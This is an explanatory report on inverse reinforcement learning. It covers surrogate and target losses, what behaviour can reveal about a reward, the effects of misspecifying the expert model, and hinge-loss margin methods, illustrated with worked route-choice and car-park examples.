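# Surrogate losses in inverse reinforcement learning and the rewards they recover

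## Inferring a reward and why a substitute loss is needed

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function, a rule that gives each situation a number, from observed behaviour or stated preferences. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function and an algorithm searches by trial and error for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, credit Kalman (1964) with the control-theory version, inverse optimal control, and Stuart Russell (1998) with the version that machine learning adopted. IRL is also closely related to dynamic discrete choice in economics, and Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the two fields independently arrived at similar mathematics.

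Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour because people can often do a task well without being able to write down what they are optimising. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of highway driving. A driver trades off following distance, the kerb, pedestrians, speed, a slight preference for the middle lane and a dislike of frequent lane changes, and a reward function needs a weight for each. Abbeel and Ng doubted that they could state these weights, even though they knew how to drive. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is a model of route preferences for Google Maps. Its developers fitted 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and the model improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

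An inverse reinforcement learning method needs a measure of how wrong a candidate reward is. The target loss is the error that a user of the reward cares about, but no method can minimise it directly. Every method therefore minimises a substitute, called a surrogate loss, and methods with different surrogates can infer different rewards from the same data.

### States, policies and feature expectations

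The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which has states, actions, transition probabilities (the chance of each next state, given the current state and action), a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. It also has a reward function R, which IRL has to infer. A policy π is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. Its return is the expected discounted sum of rewards, and an optimal policy has the highest possible return.

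Many methods assume that the reward is linear in features. The features φ(s) are d measurements of a state, such as whether the car is in the middle lane, and the reward is R(s) = w·φ(s), where w is a list of d weights. The weights stay the same at every step, so they come out of the sum:

return of π = E[w·φ(s₀) + γ w·φ(s₁) + γ² w·φ(s₂) + …] = w·μ(π), where μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

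The vector μ(π) holds the policy's feature expectations. If the reward is linear in the features, two policies with the same feature expectations have the same return whatever the weights.

In an example constructed for this report, a driver crosses town in three steps, with discount factor γ = 0.9. Two features describe each step: whether the car is on a main road, and whether it is in a congestion charge zone. Route A uses the main road on steps 1 and 2, for a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, and passes through the charge zone on steps 2 and 3, for a total of 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. The table adds three other routes and gives every route's return under the driver's true weights, w* = (1, −0.5), and under a mistaken guess, ŵ = (1, −0.1), which penalizes the charge zone too little.

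| Route | Main road | Charge zone | Feature expectations | Return under w* | Return under ŵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | steps 1, 2 | steps 2, 3 | (1.90, 1.71) | 1.045 | 1.729 |
| B | step 2 | never | (0.90, 0) | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| C | step 1 | steps 1, 2, 3 | (1.00, 2.71) | −0.355 | 0.729 |
| D | never | never | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Nothing in these routes is random, so each expectation is a plain sum. If a driver's route varies, an analyst averages over the recorded trips. For example, four trips on A and one on B give (1.70, 1.37). As Audiffren, Valko and colleagues (2015) point out in *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, without discounting, the sum for a feature that takes only the values 0 and 1 counts how many times it equals 1. Route A would then score (2, 2).

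### The inverse problem and the zero reward

The data are either demonstrations or pairwise preferences. A demonstration records the states an expert passed through and, usually, the actions they took. A pairwise preference is a person's judgment that one option is better than another. Demonstrations are easy to collect when people already do the task; Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention car makers that learn from their customers' driving. Pairwise preferences take more mental effort to provide, but they can cover options that no competent expert would demonstrate. For example, if a driver always takes route A, we can ask how they compare routes C and D, which their driving doesn't show.

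In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed the problem of inferring a decision process's reward from demonstrations of optimal behaviour, given everything about the process except its reward. They began with the case in which the analyst knows the expert's whole policy, and characterised every reward that makes that policy optimal.

The condition is short. Write P₁ for the matrix of transition probabilities when the expert's action is taken in each state, Pₐ for the matrix under some other action a, and P₁(i) and Pₐ(i) for their rows at state i. If the expert's policy continues for ever, the values of the states are V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R. The reward here depends only on the state, so the expert collects R(i) in state i whichever action follows, and the actions differ only in where they lead. The expert is therefore optimal exactly when

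(P₁(i) − Pₐ(i))·V ≥ 0 for every state i and every other action a.

In words, no single departure from the expert's choice leads to better states on average. If R = 0, every value in V is zero and each inequality becomes 0 ≥ 0. The zero reward therefore satisfies the condition for any expert in any environment. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dismiss it as degenerate because it makes every policy optimal. With w = (0, 0), all four routes across town have a return of 0, so a driver who takes A and a driver who takes C are both optimal.

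Excluding the zero reward does little good, because any reward that fits the behaviour still fits when scaled down to a millionth of its size. Komanduru and Honorio also show that if one reward makes the expert's policy strictly better than each departure from it, infinitely many do, even when rescaled copies of a reward count as one. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* treats this degeneracy as the key issue and uses heuristics to pick a reward that separates the expert's policy as widely as possible from the others. Requiring the observed behaviour to be optimal therefore doesn't single out a reward, and in practice much of the choice depends on the loss.

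### Three aims and their target losses

What counts as a good answer depends on what the reward is for.

Someone may only want to reproduce the expert's behaviour. Let π_w be the policy that is optimal under weights w, and π_E the expert's. The target loss is then the wrong-choice error, the probability that the two disagree in a state drawn from those the expert meets:

L_choice(w) = Pr[π_w(s) ≠ π_E(s)]

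The mistaken guess ŵ is perfect by this standard in the example, because A ranks first under both ŵ and w*.

A more lenient version asks only that the learner perform as well as the expert. In *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, Syed, Bowling and Schapire set the goal of finding a policy at least as good as the expert's under a reward that the learner does not know. Abbeel and Ng give an algorithm that finds policies that perform nearly as well as the expert under this reward, and state that it need not recover the expert's true reward.

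Ranking is more demanding. The user wants the reward to order options correctly, including options that nobody would choose, and the target loss is the probability of getting a pair the wrong way round or tied:

L_rank(w) = Pr[w·μ(better) ≤ w·μ(worse)]

ŵ misorders one of the six pairs formed by the four routes. It ranks C above D, but the driver would rather crawl through side streets (D) than pay the charge on every step (C). The ranking loss is therefore 1/6, although the wrong-choice error is zero.

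The remaining aim is to recover the reward for use elsewhere, in an environment with different transitions or different options. The natural target loss is regret under the true reward:

L_regret(w) = max over π of w*·μ′(π) − w*·μ′(π_w)

where μ′ denotes feature expectations in the new environment. Suppose roadworks close A and B. The guess ŵ now sends the driver along C, for a true return of −0.355, when D was available at 0. The regret is 0.355, from a reward that reproduced the driver's choice without error while all the roads were open.

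Economists have mostly wanted this last kind of answer. Rawat and Rust give the example of Danish car taxes. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied little, so there was no behaviour under a low tax to imitate. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated car buyers' preferences under the existing tax and used them to compute what would happen under others. In machine learning, *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) makes a similar case for learning rewards rather than policies, because a slight change in the environment, such as in how noisy the transitions are, can make a learned policy unusable while the reward still applies. This argument holds if the recovered reward is correct in the states reached in the new environment. Gleave and Toyer warn that rewards which fit the same demonstrations can lead to different behaviour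 in states the demonstrations never reached, and the roadworks put the driver in such a state.

### Why the target losses resist minimisation

Wrong-choice error is a step function of the weights. If the main-road weight is fixed at 1 and the charge-zone weight is v, route A beats B by 1 + 1.71v, which is positive when v is above about −0.585. At v = −0.58, the driver's choice of A is optimal under these weights and the error is 0. At v = −0.59 the error is 1, and it is still 1 at v = −5. A small change from −5 in either direction leaves the error unchanged, so the slope is zero and doesn't indicate which way to move v. With many demonstrations, the average error is still constant within each region of the d-dimensional weight space, so minimizing it means searching among these regions for the one with the lowest error.

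Classification, the problem of predicting a yes-or-no label, has long had the same difficulty with its counterpart, the 0–1 loss. In *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) say that minimising the average 0–1 loss over a sample is computationally intractable for many families of predictors. They attribute this to the loss being non-convex, but note that this is not a proof. Ranking loss has the same form, with one step for each pair.

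Regret has steps too, because π_w changes only when one option overtakes another. With A and B closed, the regret is 0.355 for every v above about −0.369 and zero for every v below it. The more serious obstacle is that computing regret requires w*, which determines the reward the analyst is trying to infer.

Abbeel and Ng found a partial way round. They look for a policy whose feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's. If the true weights have length at most 1, then the return of the policy differs from the expert's by at most ε, since

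|w*·μ(π) − w*·μ(π_E)| ≤ ‖w*‖·‖μ(π) − μ(π_E)‖ ≤ ε

The distance on the right can be estimated from demonstrations without knowing w*. This guarantees performance in the environment where the expert acted, but not in a new one, where the same policy may have quite different feature expectations and there is no expert to compare it with.

### Surrogate losses

A surrogate loss is a tractable function that a method minimises in place of the target loss. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, gives the usual grounds for using one: the target is computationally hard to optimise, or it lacks properties such as smoothness that optimisation algorithms rely on. For choices and rankings the standard construction starts from the score by which the right option wins,

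m = w·(μ(right option) − μ(alternative)),

and replaces the step at m = 0 with a curve that slopes where the step is flat. *Exploiting Smoothness in Statistical Learning, Sequential Prediction, and Stochastic Optimization* (2014) lists the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), and the logistic loss, log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), among the common choices. The squared loss, in its simplest form, is (1 − m)². The values below, worked here, sketch the three curves over the step. The logistic loss uses logarithms to base 2, so that it meets the top of the step at m = 0.

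| Score m | Step | Hinge | Logistic | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 3 | 3.07 | 9 |
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 1.89 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 | 4 |

All three curves slope downward at scores below zero, where the wrong option wins, so their slope gives the direction in which to move the weights. Above zero, the hinge loss reaches zero at a score of 1 and stays there, while the logistic loss keeps falling but never reaches zero. The squared loss falls until 1 and then rises, which penalises a reward for making the right option win by too much. Bartlett and colleagues plot a truncated version of the squared loss that stays at zero above 1.

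All three losses are convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on the curve never passes below it. Any local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, so an algorithm that keeps going downhill approaches the lowest value. The score m is linear in w when the two options' feature expectations are fixed, so each loss is convex in w, and so is its average over the data. Fitting the weights is therefore a convex programme, for which efficient methods exist. This guarantee doesn't hold for a neural network reward, because the score is no longer linear in the parameters, although the slope of the loss is still useful.

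The curves also lie on or above the step everywhere. Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan describe surrogates in general as convex upper bounds or approximations. Because the hinge loss is an upper bound, an average hinge loss of 0.05 over a set of comparisons means that at most 5 per cent of them come out wrong. But a high surrogate loss does not imply many wrong choices. Under the driver's true weights, route A beats B by only 0.145, so the true reward has a hinge loss of 0.855 on that comparison, although its wrong-choice error is zero.

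Multiplying the true weights by 10 changes none of the driver's choices, but it raises the score to 1.45 and reduces the hinge loss to zero. The hinge loss is zero for any multiple above about 6.9. The logistic loss keeps falling as the multiple grows, while the squared loss is lowest at about 6.9 and rises beyond it. So on a single comparison, three reasonable surrogates lead to different conclusions about the size of a reward whose direction is already correct. When choices are noisy, the direction can differ too, and minimizing a surrogate may not minimize its target. A surrogate is called consistent if minimizing it also minimizes the target.

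The classification theory behind these curves takes the correct labels as given in the data. It therefore addresses the steps in the target losses but not the unknown w* in the regret. A method designed for transfer must get information about w* from another source, such as an assumption about how the expert chooses, demonstrations in several environments, or comparisons that include options the expert never took.

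## What behaviour can and cannot reveal about a reward

Every surrogate loss assumes a model of how the expert's reward leads to behaviour. The suboptimality loss measures how far the expert's return falls short of the best return under a candidate reward. It assumes an optimal expert, because it reaches zero only if no policy does better. A likelihood loss assumes an expert who chooses noisily but takes better options more often. With unlimited demonstrations, a method finds a reward that predicts the expert's behaviour under the method's own model. If two rewards predict the same behaviour, further demonstrations cannot distinguish them. Identifiability, the extent to which unlimited data determine the reward, therefore depends on the assumed expert as well as on the data.

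*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out exactly what behaviour leaves undetermined about the reward for three kinds of expert. An optimal expert takes only actions with the highest long-run value. A softmax expert takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/τ), where Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking a and acting optimally afterwards, and the temperature τ sets how noisy the choices are. A maximum causal entropy expert follows the same formula, but its Q allows for the expert's own randomness later on. This Q values each future state at τ log Σ exp(Q/τ), summed over the actions there, instead of at the value of the best action.

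### Potential shaping

Skalse and colleagues let the reward depend on the state, the action and the next state, and write it R(s, a, s′). Potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999, starts by assigning an arbitrary number Φ(s), the potential, to each state, with zero at any state where the task ends. The new reward is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose a traveller goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the end, earning 1 on the first step and 5 on the second. With γ = 0.9, the discounted total is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. A potential of 10 at state 2 and 0 elsewhere raises the first reward by 0.9 × 10 = 9 and lowers the second by 10, so the traveller now earns 10 and then −5. The discounted total is still 10 − 0.9 × 5 = 5.5.

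The same cancellation happens on any path. Each step adds the discounted potential of the state it reaches, and the next step subtracts the same amount, so the path's total discounted reward changes only by −Φ(s₀), where Φ(s₀) is the potential of the starting state. Comparisons between policies don't change, because every path from the same state shifts by the same amount. If state 1 had a potential of 4, for example, every path from it would lose 4.

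A noisy expert's choices don't expose the change either. As Rawat and Rust put it, choice probabilities reveal only differences in Q within a state:

log(π(a|s) / π(b|s)) = (Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)) / τ.

Shaping lowers Q(s, a) by Φ(s) for every action in state s, and the subtraction removes it.

We can also run the argument backwards, from the expert's policy to the rewards that fit it. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, use a formula for every reward that produces a given maximum entropy policy over a fixed number of steps. For a task that runs for ever, at temperature 1, the formula becomes

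r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(S′)],

where r(s, a) is the average immediate reward and V is the value of each state to the expert. The analyst may choose any V at all, and each choice gives exactly one reward that reproduces the policy. In a problem with 100 states and 4 actions there are 400 average rewards to find, but only 300 free choice probabilities, because the four in each state sum to 1. The 100 missing numbers are the 100 values of V.

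The simplest choice is V = 0, which makes the reward equal to the logarithm of the policy. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) shows that this reward gives the same difference in value between any two policies as the true reward does, provided that the dynamics and the discount factor are those the expert faced. An analyst who wants only such differences does not need to find the true reward.

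### Redistribution over successor states

An action often has several possible outcomes, and the expert chooses before knowing which will happen. Redistribution over successor states is any change to the reward that preserves its average over those outcomes, E[R(s, a, S′)], for every state and action. Such a change can assign any reward to transitions that never occur.

Suppose a driver who turns into a certain street finds a free parking space half the time. One reward gives 4 for finding a space and 0 for not finding one. Another gives 2 in both cases, and a third gives −10 for finding a space and 14 for not finding one. All three average 2, so the driver turns into the street equally often under each, even though the third reward is higher when the driver finds no space. The analyst can rule out this redistribution of reward between outcomes by restricting the reward to depend only on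 the state and action.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the behaviour of a softmax or maximum causal entropy expert determines the reward exactly up to potential shaping and redistribution, provided the temperature is known. If the temperature is unknown, the behaviour doesn't determine the reward's scale either, because doubling every reward and the temperature leaves the choice probabilities unchanged.

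### Optimality-preserving changes

An optimal expert reveals much less. An optimality-preserving change replaces R with any reward R′ for which some function Ψ of the states satisfies

E[R′(s, a, S′) + γΨ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(s) for every state and action,

with equality exactly when a is optimal under R. Here Ψ is a new value for each state, which the analyst may pick freely. The optimal actions must earn just enough to attain it, and every other action may earn any smaller amount. Potential shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive constant all belong to this class. With 100 states, 4 actions and one optimal action in each state, the analyst can choose the 100 values and then lower the average rewards of the other 300 actions as far as they like.

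Skalse and colleagues prove that an optimal expert's behaviour determines the reward only up to these changes, provided the expert sometimes takes each action that ties for best. This condition excludes the zero reward, under which all actions tie, unless the expert uses every action.

For a small case, worked here, let a driver choose once between three car parks, north, east and south. Compare the rewards (3, 2, 0) and (3, −50, 0). An optimal driver parks in the north under both, so no number of trips can tell them apart. A softmax driver with temperature 1 behaves quite differently:

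| Reward for north, east, south | North | East | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2, 0) | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% |
| (3, −50, 0) | 95.3% | almost never | 4.7% |

Ten trips are already informative, since a driver with the rewards (3, 2, 0) has only a 5 per cent chance of avoiding the east car park on all ten. The softmax driver's choices still don't determine the level of the rewards, because (5, 4, 2) gives the same percentages as (3, 2, 0). The assumption of unlimited data is also unrealistic. If the east car park has a reward of −50, the driver parks there about once in 10²³ trips, so no real record could distinguish −50 from −60.

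The difference matters if the north car park closes. Under (3, 2, 0) the driver should then go east, and under (3, −50, 0) south. We cannot tell from optimal behaviour which reward the driver has, but we can from the softmax driver's choices. Van der Laan and colleagues prove more generally that if some actions become unavailable and the rest lead where they always did, the old choice probabilities determine how a softmax expert of this kind would choose among the remaining actions.

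*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) connects these results to what a user might want from the reward. It shows that two rewards rank all policies in the same order if and only if they differ only by potential shaping, redistribution and positive scaling. The table shows what unlimited data guarantee if the expert fits the model and the environment stays the same.

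| Expert | Optimal policies | Order of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | determined | determined |
| Maximum causal entropy | determined | determined |
| Optimal, uses every tied action | determined | not determined, except in special cases |
| Optimal, leaves some tied actions unused | not determined | not determined |

An optimal expert is enough if the user cares only about wrong choices, but recovering a ranking requires an expert who makes mistakes.

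These results assume that the expert's whole policy is known, but demonstrations show only what the expert does in the states it visits. The difference is small for a softmax or maximum causal entropy expert, which occasionally takes every action and so eventually reaches every reachable state. An optimal expert, however, may never enter large parts of the environment. Skalse and colleagues show that the reward in those parts is almost unconstrained. It only must not make leaving the expert's usual path worthwhile, and a low enough reward for the step that leaves the path can ensure this.

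### New dynamics and new discount factors

The guarantees in the table hold only for the environment in which the expert acted. In the example of the driver looking for a parking space, the three rewards that all averaged 2 would average 3.6, 2 and −7.6 on a new street that has a free space 90 per cent of the time.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the transition probabilities differ between the old environment and the new one, even slightly, then for any average we choose, some reward fits the old behaviour perfectly and has that average in the new environment. For example, if the chance of a space is 50 per cent in the old street and 51 per cent in the new one, rewards of 4,902 for a space and −4,898 for none still average 2 in the old street but average 100 in the new one (calculated for this report). A method that prefers small rewards would avoid such an answer, but because of that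 preference, not because the driver's behaviour rules it out.

Ng and colleagues' proof that potential shaping preserves optimal policies under any dynamics needs a reward that depends on the next state. Rawat and Rust warn that when rewards depend only on the state and action, those that fit the same choices can predict different behaviour under new dynamics. In the example with the traveller, shaping adds 9 to the action taken in state 1 and subtracts 10 in state 2. If a new road makes the same action lead from state 1 straight to the end, the traveller still gets the 9 but avoids the penalty. If the 9 were attached to the transition from state 1 to state 2 instead, the traveller would not receive it on the new road.

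The changes also stop cancelling out when the discount factor is different. At γ = 0.8 they add 9 − 0.8 × 10 = 1 to the traveller's total, so a path through state 2 looks better than it should. With a potential of 1,000, the error would be 100. Skalse and Abate prove that for all three experts, any change in the dynamics or the discount factor removes the guarantee that the inferred reward has the right optimal policies. For the discount factor, their proof requires only that actions have some effect on where the expert goes.

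### When the expert doesn't fit the model

So far, the analyst's assumption about what kind of expert they are observing has been correct. Skalse and Abate also ask which mistakes about the expert are harmless. A mistake is harmless if every reward the analyst could infer still has the right optimal policies or, under a stricter definition, still puts all policies in the right order.

If an analyst assumes that the expert follows a softmax policy, the inferred reward has the right optimal policies exactly when the real expert takes every action with positive probability and takes the optimal actions most often. How the expert divides the remaining choices doesn't matter. Suppose a driver's true rewards are 3 for parking in the north, 2 for the east and 0 for the south, and the driver parks in the north on 90 per cent of trips and in each of the others on 5 per cent. With the lowest reward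 set to zero, the analyst infers rewards of 2.89, 0 and 0. These identify the best car park but lose the driver's preference for east over south.

The temperature is the only thing the analyst can get wrong and still rank all policies correctly. A driver with rewards (3, 2, 0) and temperature 2 makes the same choices as one with rewards (1.5, 1, 0) and temperature 1, so the error only rescales the reward. For a maximum causal entropy expert, the analyst can likewise be wrong only about how much weight the expert puts on randomness.

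Confusing the two noisy experts can lead an analyst to infer the wrong optimal action. In an example worked here, with γ = 0.9 and temperature 1, one action ends the task with a reward of 1. Another gives no reward and leads to a state with three actions, each of which gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. Stopping at once is optimal, since 1 is more than 0.9. But a maximum causal entropy expert values the state with three actions at 1 + log 3 ≈ 2.10, so it continues about 71 per cent of the time. An analyst who assumes a softmax expert would conclude that continuing is better.

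An analyst who assumes that the expert is optimal must treat everything the expert does as optimal, including errors. If a driver parks in the east out of habit, the analyst will infer a reward that favours the east.

Mistakes about the dynamics or the discount factor are just as serious, and Skalse and Abate prove that even small ones can be. In an example worked out for this report, an expert can stop for a reward of 4, or continue for −40 now and 50 one step later. The expert discounts at 0.9, but the analyst assumes 0.85. At temperature 1, the expert's choices show that continuing is better by 1. The analyst can explain this with a reward of 0 for stopping, or 35 now and −40 one step later for continuing.

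| | True reward | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 4 | 0 |
| Continue | −40, then 50 | 35, then −40 |
| Advantage of continuing at γ = 0.9 | 1 | −1 |
| Advantage of continuing at γ = 0.85 | −1.5 | 1 |

Optimising the inferred reward leads to the wrong action whichever discount factor the user adopts. The analyst could not detect this from the fit, which reproduces the expert's choice probabilities exactly. Skalse and Abate note that any policy which takes every action with positive probability is a softmax policy for some reward. If the reward is unrestricted, a perfect fit is therefore not evidence that the expert model is correct.

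These worst-case results show that a wrong answer is possible, but a particular method may well find a better one. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which wrong models of the expert led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved. Most methods use models that could be much improved. They assume that people discount by a constant factor per step and are neutral about risk, whereas behavioural research suggests that people discount the near future more steeply than the distant future and are often sensitive to risk.

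Learning the expert model from the same behaviour as the reward is difficult. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that a learner that looks for the simplest combination of reward and expert model will always have degenerate solutions available.

### Information that narrows the class

One remedy is to specify the reward of a reference action in every state. Suppose an expert can always quit, quitting ends the task, and we know that quitting has reward 0. At temperature 1, the probability of quitting then gives the value of the state, V(s) = −log π(quit|s), and the formula for r(s, a) determines the reward uniquely.

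For example, suppose an expert with γ = 0.9 quits 20 per cent of the time in state 1 and otherwise moves to state 2, where they quit half the time and otherwise finish. States 1 and 2 have values log 5 ≈ 1.61 and log 2 ≈ 0.69, so the reward for moving on from state 1 is log 0.8 + 1.61 − 0.9 × 0.69 ≈ 0.76.

The recovered reward is correct only if the reward assumed for the reference action is correct. If quitting in state 2 actually has a reward of −1, the true reward for moving on is 1.66, but the expert would behave in exactly the same way. Rawat and Rust therefore call the assumption "far from innocuous". It is easier to defend when the reference action has a natural meaning. For example, in a study of serial fiction that they describe, Lee and colleagues (2026) set the reward for stopping reading to zero.

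Van der Laan and colleagues prove that it is also enough to know something weaker, the average reward in each state under some reference policy. This average could come from a separate dataset that records rewards, or from a convention, such as requiring the rewards in each state to sum to zero. A convention picks out a single reward, which may not be the true one.

Another remedy is to watch experts with the same reward under different dynamics. If the reward depends on the state and action, the formula for r(s, a) must give the same answer in both environments, so

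log π₁(a|s) − log π₂(a|s) = [V₂(s) − γE₂V₂(S′)] − [V₁(s) − γE₁V₁(S′)].

With 100 states and 4 actions, this gives 400 equations for 200 unknown values. If the dynamics are identical, the equations don't narrow down the reward, because any V₁ = V₂ solves them. Rawat and Rust report a proof by Cao and colleagues (2021) that two environments with sufficiently different dynamics determine the reward up to a constant. Behaviour can't reveal the constant, because adding the same amount to every reward in a task that never ends doesn't change any choices.

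In the traveller example, the bonus of 9 and the penalty of 10 cancel as long as every path from state 1 runs through state 2. If we also observe travellers who can take a road that skips state 2, their choices show which reward is right, because the reward with the bonus predicts that they will take that road far more often than the original reward does.

The user may not need to identify the reward fully. According to Rawat and Rust, Rolland and colleagues (2022) found conditions on the dynamics under which a reward transfers to new environments even though the data don't fully determine it. Yao and colleagues (2024) showed that the behaviour of experts with different planning horizons can reveal the discount factor along with the reward.

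Skalse and colleagues suggest collecting data from several environments rather than combining different kinds of data from one. They prove that combining two sources reduces uncertainty about the reward if each rules out rewards that the other permits, but they observe that most sources leave similar uncertainty when the environment is fixed.

Finally, the analyst can restrict the form of the reward. If the reward has d weights on fixed features, adding an arbitrary potential for every state usually produces a reward that those features cannot represent, so the choice of features rules out much of the class before any data arrive. Shehab and colleagues study rewards that change over time, where the expert's behaviour leaves one value undetermined for every state at every step. They look for the reward that changes least often. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step, extends a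 constant reward as far as it can explain the behaviour, and starts a new one where it no longer can. They prove that this gives the fewest possible changes, though real preferences may change more often.

Without such information, which of the fitting rewards is recovered depends on the method. A hinge loss, for instance, favours a reward under which the expert's behaviour scores higher than the alternatives by a set margin.

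## Hinge losses and the margin by which the expert must win

Many rewards make an expert's behaviour optimal, some only barely. Margin methods search for a reward under which the expert beats other policies, either by an amount the analyst sets or by as much as possible. This rules out the zero reward, under which every policy ties.

### Ng and Russell's linear programme

Ng and Russell's first algorithm keeps the optimality condition (P₁(i) − Pₐ(i))·V ≥ 0 as a constraint and adds an objective. In each state it takes the gap between the expert's action and the best of the other actions, and it maximises the sum of these gaps. As Martin explains in lecture notes on the method, Ng and Russell also considered small rewards more natural than large ones, so the objective subtracts a penalty on the size of the reward:

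maximise Σᵢ minₐ (P₁(i) − Pₐ(i))·V − λ Σᵢ |R(i)|, where V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R and |R(i)| ≤ R_max

The analyst chooses λ and the bound R_max. Without a bound, the objective could grow indefinitely, because doubling the reward would double every gap. The minimum is not linear, but the programme can replace it with a new variable for each state that must not exceed any of that state's gaps. Similar variables replace the absolute values, so an ordinary linear programming solver can solve the problem.

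Our own example uses the same driver, who always parks in the north and never in the east or south, with R_max set to 1. The gap is the reward for the north minus the larger of the other two. Raising the north's reward from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the gap and λ to the penalty. Lowering both of the other rewards from 0 to −1 adds another 1 to the gap and 2λ to the penalty.

| Penalty λ | Recovered reward for north, east, south |
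|---|---|
| below 0.5 | (1, −1, −1) |
| between 0.5 and 1 | (1, 0, 0) |
| above 1 | (0, 0, 0) |

The driver's behaviour is the same in every row. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes this pattern in Ng and Russell's results, where a larger penalty gives a simpler reward that is non-zero in only a few states. A large enough penalty brings back the zero reward that the method was meant to avoid.

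The programme needs a constraint for every state, which is impossible when there are infinitely many. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) summarise Ng and Russell's solution, which is to sample some states, make the reward linear in features, and replace the optimality condition with a soft penalty in case no weights satisfy it.

### Abbeel and Ng's max-margin step

Abbeel and Ng compare whole policies instead of single actions. There are too many policies to list in advance, so their algorithm builds a list as it goes. Given the policies π₁, …, π_k found so far, it chooses the weights that separate the expert from all of them by the widest margin t:

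maximise t subject to w·μ(π_E) ≥ w·μ(π_j) + t for every j, and ‖w‖ ≤ 1

The algorithm then finds the best policy under these weights, adds it to the list and repeats. It stops when t falls to a small tolerance ε. At that point, no weights of length 1 or less give the expert a return more than ε above that of every listed policy, so some mixture of the listed policies earns within ε of the expert's return, whatever the true weights are.

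This guarantee covers the policy but not the weights, which can depend on where the algorithm starts. In a smaller example than the earlier one, worked out for this report, route A uses a main road, route B a tunnel and route C neither, so their features are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). The expert always takes A. If the list starts with C, the algorithm chooses the weights (1, 0). If it starts with B, it chooses (0.71, −0.71). Route A is the best route under both, so the algorithm adds the expert's own route to the list, t falls to zero and it stops. Both runs produce the same behaviour, but only the second reward penalises the tunnel.

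Maximising t with weights of length at most 1 is equivalent to fixing the margin at 1 and finding the shortest weights that achieve it. The expert must then beat every listed policy by at least this margin, even a policy that differs from the expert in a single step. Such a policy has nearly the same feature expectations as the expert, so only very large weights can produce a margin of 1 between them.

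### Maximum margin planning

In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) made the margin grow with the difference between the alternative behaviour and the expert's. They applied the method to route planning for outdoor mobile robots.

Suppose there are n demonstrations, possibly in different environments. Let μᵢᴱ be the expert's feature expectations in demonstration i, and let μᵢ(π) be those of an alternative policy π in the same environment. The analyst also chooses a function Dᵢ(π) that measures how far π departs from the demonstration, such as the expected number of steps it spends in places the expert avoided. Dᵢ is zero for the expert's own behaviour. The method requires

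w·μᵢᴱ ≥ w·μᵢ(π) + Dᵢ(π) for every demonstration i and every policy π.

If some weights make the expert strictly better than every alternative, multiplying them by a large enough number satisfies all these conditions. The method therefore looks for the weights with the smallest norm that satisfy the conditions, by minimising ½‖w‖².

Real experts are rarely so tidy. If a driver takes A on Monday and C on Tuesday with nothing else changed, no weights can make each route beat the other. The remedy is to give each demonstration a slack variable ζᵢ, the amount by which it may fall short, and to charge for the slack:

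minimise (λ/2)‖w‖² + (1/n) Σᵢ ζᵢ subject to w·μᵢᴱ + ζᵢ ≥ w·μᵢ(π) + Dᵢ(π) for every i and π

Here λ sets the price of long weights relative to slack. For any given w, the cheapest choice is to make each ζᵢ just large enough to satisfy its most demanding condition:

ζᵢ = max over π of [w·μᵢ(π) + Dᵢ(π)] − w·μᵢᴱ

This is never negative, because the expert's own policy is one of the candidates and gives exactly zero. Substituting it into the objective removes the slack variables and the constraints, which leaves

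J(w) = (λ/2)‖w‖² + (1/n) Σᵢ { max over π of [w·μᵢ(π) + Dᵢ(π)] − w·μᵢᴱ }.

The expression in braces is a hinge loss. If there is only one alternative and the expert outscores it by m, the loss is max(0, D − m), which is the hinge curve from the first section when D = 1. With many alternatives, the loss depends on the one with the highest score after its bonus D is added.

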